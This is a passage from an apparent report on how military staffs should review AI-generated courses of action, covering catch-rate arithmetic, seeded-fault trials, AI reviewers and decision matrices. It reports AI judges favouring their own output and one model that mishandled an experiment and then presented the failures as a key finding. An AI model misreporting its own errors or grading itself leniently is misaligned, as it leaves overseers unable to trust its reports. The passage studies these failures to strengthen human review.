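Discussion after the separate judgements can also help. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 machine-written research proposals. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, close to chance. Afterwards, preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time.

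Even after the discussion, agreement across all levels of confidence was 49%, and the 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons. But asking reviewers how sure they are takes little effort, and the discussion transcripts show that some disagreements arose only because one person had misread the text.

### Hiding the author

Reviewers should not know which options came from a machine. Hiding the source is meant to stop people from trusting or dismissing an option because of it, but may make little difference to an AI reviewer. In the experiment behind *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents did not give meaningfully higher grades to code labelled as their own company's, and they slightly preferred code labelled as human work. Yet *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models favoured their own output even after researchers controlled for its quality.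 One explanation is that models prefer familiar text, in which case they would favour their own style even without a label.

The staff should therefore put every option into one format and style, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas. Someone then has to compare each new version with the original, because an editor may fill a gap that the reviewers were supposed to find. After scoring, the reviewers can guess whether a person or an AI wrote each option. If they are right about half the time, the rewriting hid the source.

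Including at least one option written by the staff's own officers makes it possible to hide which options came from the machine, and gives the review a baseline for comparison. If reviewers miss more flaws in the machine's options than in the officers', the commander should know. Writing the extra option takes officers' time, and there seems to be no direct evidence that mixing improves a military review.

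### How many options to review

Suppose a machine planner produces 100 options and 20 of them are flawed. A review that catches 60% of the flawed ones stops 12 and passes 8. If it also wrongly rejects 10% of the 80 sound options, it passes 72 of those. The commander's staff then has 80 approved options, of which 10% are flawed. In general:

flawed share of approved options = f(1 − c) ÷ [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − r)]

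Here f is the share of options that were flawed at the start, c is the catch rate, and r is the share of sound options that the review rejects.

If the planner produces 1,000 options instead of 100 and the staff still has, say, 50 hours to review them, the time for each option drops from 30 minutes to three. The catch rate in the second column is an assumption, since nobody has measured how far it would fall.

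| | 100 options, 60% catch rate | 1,000 options, 30% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed options received | 20 | 200 |
| Flawed options approved | 8 | 140 |
| Sound options approved | 72 | 720 |
| Flawed share of approved options | 10% | 16% |

Without review, 20% of the options would be flawed, so the quick review has achieved very little for 50 hours of work. If its catch rate fell to 10%, the same as its rate of wrong rejections, it would not reduce that share.

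The number of options does not appear in the formula, so a careful review of ten would also leave 10% flawed, but would take five hours instead of 50. A commander who needs one sound option gains little safety from 90 more options. If a fifth of the options are flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that three options are all flawed is less than 1%. But options from one planner often share a flaw, so choosing three that use different methods is better than taking the three with the highest scores.

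Short reviews also favour well-written options, because an officer with three minutes has time to judge an option's presentation but not to find out whether it would succeed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI research proposals with papers that people published in 2026. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals lower than the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success.

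The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, in a test of paid design work, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the job. A reviewer who reads a plan's summary but not its timetable could make the same mistake.

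*TASTE* provides some evidence of what short reviews are worth. Its researchers scored 15 proposals in 90 minutes and discussed them for another hour, a total of 10 minutes per proposal. Before the discussion, their preferences agreed little more often than chance. A reader commenting on the paper doubted that 10 minutes was long enough to form a considered opinion. But nobody varied the time, so longer reading might not have helped.

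### What a second reviewer adds

How much a second reviewer improves a low catch rate depends on which flaws that person finds. Suppose ten of the 20 flawed options have calculation errors and the other ten have omissions. The first reviewer catches 90% of the calculation errors and 30% of the omissions, which is 12 of the 20, or 60%. Every second reviewer in the table also catches 60% when working alone.

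| Second reviewer | Flawed options that both miss | Combined catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finds exactly the same flaws as the first | 8 | 60% |
| Also catches 90% of errors and 30% of omissions, but not always the same ones | 5 | 75% |
| Catches 60% of each | 3.2 | 84% |
| Catches 30% of errors and 90% of omissions | 1.4 | 93% |

A reviewer who finds exactly the same flaws can make the result worse. If that reviewer wrongly rejects another 10% of the sound options, fewer than 65 sound ones remain alongside the 8 flawed ones, and the flawed share rises from 10% to 11%.

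For the port, an intelligence officer or a harbour master would be a better second reviewer than another logistics officer, because they would ask about different things. A second AI reviewer could likewise repeat the first one's mistakes. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five AI judges graded AI models' assessments of the risk of doing business with merchants, including their own. Their grades were on average 0.46 points higher than the consensus of 26 payment experts, and averaging the five judges' grades would not remove that leniency.

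Training an AI judge on one officer's past verdicts would also add little. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues found in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) that judges conditioned on one expert's scores matched that expert better than judges built on everyone's pooled scores. Such a judge could save the expert time, but it would probably repeat the expert's blind spots.

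### Seeded-fault trials

All of these calculations require a catch rate, which a staff can measure for its own reviews by planting known faults. Airport software does something similar by adding the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a real bag and recording whether the screener reacts.

The test starts with a plan that two experienced officers have checked and consider sound. A third officer changes one thing so that the plan would fail and, before the review, writes down what a reviewer must say to get credit. Without this record, a reviewer who rejects the plan for an unrelated reason will seem to have found the fault.

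| Planted fault | What counts as finding it |
|---|---|
| The plan uses two berths, but the latest port report says that one is closed | The reviewer names the closed berth |
| The ferries leave eight hours later and the timetable is otherwise unchanged | The reviewer shows that the 400 tonnes will be late |
| The paragraph that assigns crews is missing | The reviewer asks who will crew the ferries |
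| The last hour for recalling the ferries is missing | The reviewer asks when the commander must decide |
| The recognition signals are missing | The reviewer asks how the port's gunners will know the ferries |

Three of the five are omissions, which is roughly the same proportion as among the findings that models missed in MA-Bench. The author has to hide each deletion by renumbering the paragraphs and removing any later reference to the missing item, because a jump from paragraph 6 to paragraph 8 would let reviewers find the omission by proofreading.

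Invented faults cover only problems that someone has already thought of. Old plans with known problems can supply others. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to research, using 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions that reviewers had already graded for soundness. A headquarters could do the same with exercise plans, using the record of what went wrong as the answer key.

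The trial also needs sound plans, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every fault. Suppose a staff reviews 20 faulty plans and 20 sound ones, catches 12 faults and rejects two sound plans. The catch rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, but with so few plans the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 36% to 81% for the catch rate and 1% to 32% for the false-alarm rate.

Even a perfect result leaves room for doubt. If reviewers miss a share m of faults, the chance that they catch n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

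| Faults planted, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A staff that catches all 20 planted flaws may therefore still miss about one flaw in seven. If only five of the 20 were omissions, it may miss nearly half of all omissions. The calculation assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, so the true miss rate could be higher.

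Comparing two ways of reviewing takes more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, a staff would need about 80 seeded faults for each method. One headquarters could hardly do that in a week, but several could pool their results over a year of exercises. Hay wants the Army to study reliance on AI during rotations at its combat training centres, and to vary fatigue, stress and the way the AI presents its output. Seeded faults would suit those rotations well, because a catch rate measured when staff are rested may not hold when they are tired and under stress.

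Officers who know a trial is under way will search harder than usual, so it is better to slip an occasional faulty plan into routine work. One officer outside the review must keep a list of the faulty plans and withdraw each one before it reaches the commander.

### AI as a reviewer

An AI reviewer could read a thousand options overnight, but it is less clear whether it can tell good ones from bad ones. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals from their study in which a researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, favoured it 60% of the time, and the other 18 were close enough to 50% that their choices could have been random.

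Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking means little. Even so, it is hard to argue from these results that any of the models could replace an expert.

Two causes of the failures should worry a staff. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question behind it. Fable 5 got 69% right when the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs that answered the same one. The lower figure is more relevant to a staff because courses of action for one mission always answer the same question.

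The comparison is not exact, because Baig and colleagues told the researchers to disregard how well a proposal answered the question, while a course of action must answer the commander's directive. But an AI reviewer with this habit could easily reward an option for repeating the directive's wording. The staff should delete sentences that repeat the directive before asking for a verdict, and run each comparison in both orders.

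The reader who questioned the ten minutes also thought the models had too little chance to think and no web search. More reasoning raised Fable 5 from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved in both versions of the test. A more basic limit is that the test measures agreement with people who had only read the proposals and may have been wrong about which projects would work.

An AI reviewer may be least suitable for judging options from its own model. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five AI judges scored a set of models on a test of conversation. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen, acting as a judge, scored itself joint first, although the panel as a whole ranked it last. The judges agreed much more on a second test, where four of the five ranked the models in the same order.

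A model may also mistake its own errors for findings. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on regular tasks from their research group, Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A planning model that checks its own work could likewise enter the wrong number of berths and then report that the port is too small for the cargo.

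The best evidence in favour of AI reviewers comes from business. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had language models and human experts rank 60 business models in each of two studies. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined evaluations across language models, roles and prompts tended to resemble the experts'. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, which used data from a start-up accelerator and a competition, had also found that language models evaluated strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

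These results conflict with *TASTE* less than they seem to, because the *TASTE* scores are for single models. Combining many judgements removes errors that differ from one judgement to the next, such as a preference for whichever option comes first, but it can't remove a bias that all the models share. A ranking that resembles the experts' also doesn't show that the top strategy would succeed, and none of the start-ups faced a military adversary.

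A staff can therefore use combined AI rankings to decide which options people should read first, provided that it also sends them a random sample of the low-ranked ones. Without that sample, it won't learn what the ranking screens out. For everything else, asking the AI narrow questions is safer than asking it for verdicts. For example, an officer can check the answer to "Which tasks have no unit assigned?" in a minute.

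Seeded faults are even more useful for testing AI reviewers than people, because a model can review 299 faulty plans in an afternoon. The staff should include sound plans in this trial too, since an AI reviewer may be too harsh as well as too lenient. The judges of the merchant assessments were more lenient than the experts, whereas MA-Bench's grader reported far more critical mistakes than the planners did. The trial's result applies only to the version tested, so the staff must repeat it when the supplier updates the model.

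### Comparing the options that remain

Staffs often compare the surviving options in a decision matrix, with a row for each criterion and a column for each option. They rank the options on each criterion, with 1 as the best, and multiply each rank by the criterion's weight. They then add up each column, and the option with the lowest total is rated best.

Schropfer (2016), an Army captain, shows how easily the weights in a decision matrix can change the winner. The better option on each criterion scores 1, the other scores 2, and the lower total wins. In one example, option A is better on the more important of two criteria, and option B is better on the other. If the more important criterion has a weight of 2, A wins 4 to 5. If the staff mistakenly gives that weight to the other criterion, B wins 4 to 5. An officer could make this mistake because low numbers are good in the rest of the matrix.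 In another example, B is better on three of four criteria and leads 5 to 7 without weights. Weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1 produce an 18–18 tie, because A is better on the criterion weighted 6.

Suppose both options at the port have passed every check, and the staff estimates a 62% chance that the main approach is being watched.

| Criterion | Two naval ships | Twelve ferries | Rank of ships | Rank of ferries |
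|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected delivery | 346 tonnes | 331 tonnes | 1 | 2 |
| Delivery if the enemy guesses right | 300 tonnes | 120 tonnes | 1 | 2 |
| Last cargo ashore | Hour 40 | Hour 68 | 1 | 2 |
| Naval vessels at risk, with the escort | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cargo lost if one vessel sinks | 50% | 8% | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | | 7 | 8 |

The naval ships win by 7 to 8. If the commander cares more about naval vessels and gives that row a weight of 2, the options tie at 9. With a weight of 3, the ferries win by 10 to 11.

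The winner can also change when the weights stay the same. Suppose the machine planner adds a third option, in which eleven ferries follow an unarmed navy survey boat that joins them two hours late. It would deliver a little less than the twelve ferries, finish later, put one naval vessel at risk and lose slightly more cargo with each ferry. Nobody would choose this option, because it is worse than the twelve ferries on every row, but it ranks ahead of the naval ships on the last two rows and pushes them from second place to third.

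| | Two naval ships | Twelve ferries | Eleven ferries and a survey boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks on the five criteria | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 13 |

The ferries now win by 8 to 9, although nothing about the ferries or the naval ships has changed. A planner that produces near-copies in seconds can change the result this way by accident, and an officer who favours the ferries could do it on purpose. The staff should therefore remove near-copies before ranking the courses of action.

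Ranks also hide the size of each difference. The naval ships get the same credit for 15 more tonnes of expected delivery as for 180 more tonnes when the enemy guesses right. No intelligence officer can estimate the chance of a watch on the main approach to within three points, yet if that chance rose from 62% to just over 65%, the 15-tonne advantage would disappear and the ferries would win the original matrix by 7 to 8.

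Scores from 1 to 10 would preserve the size of the differences, but people use such scales inconsistently. Hirota and colleagues collected about 3,000 expert scores on 300 product ideas and found that the experts disagreed substantially on exact scores but agreed more on rough selections. A staff could therefore mark each row "clearly better", "about the same" or "clearly worse". Expected delivery would then be about the same for both options, the naval ships would be clearly better on two rows, and the ferries would be clearly better on the other two.

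That is a tie, which describes the choice more accurately than 7 to 8. The staff can set the weights before anyone reads the options, and try a few other weights to see whether the winner changes. If it does, the commander needs to see the underlying figures. The naval ships would finish 28 hours earlier and deliver 180 tonnes more if the enemy guesses right, and the commander has to decide whether that is worth risking three naval ships.
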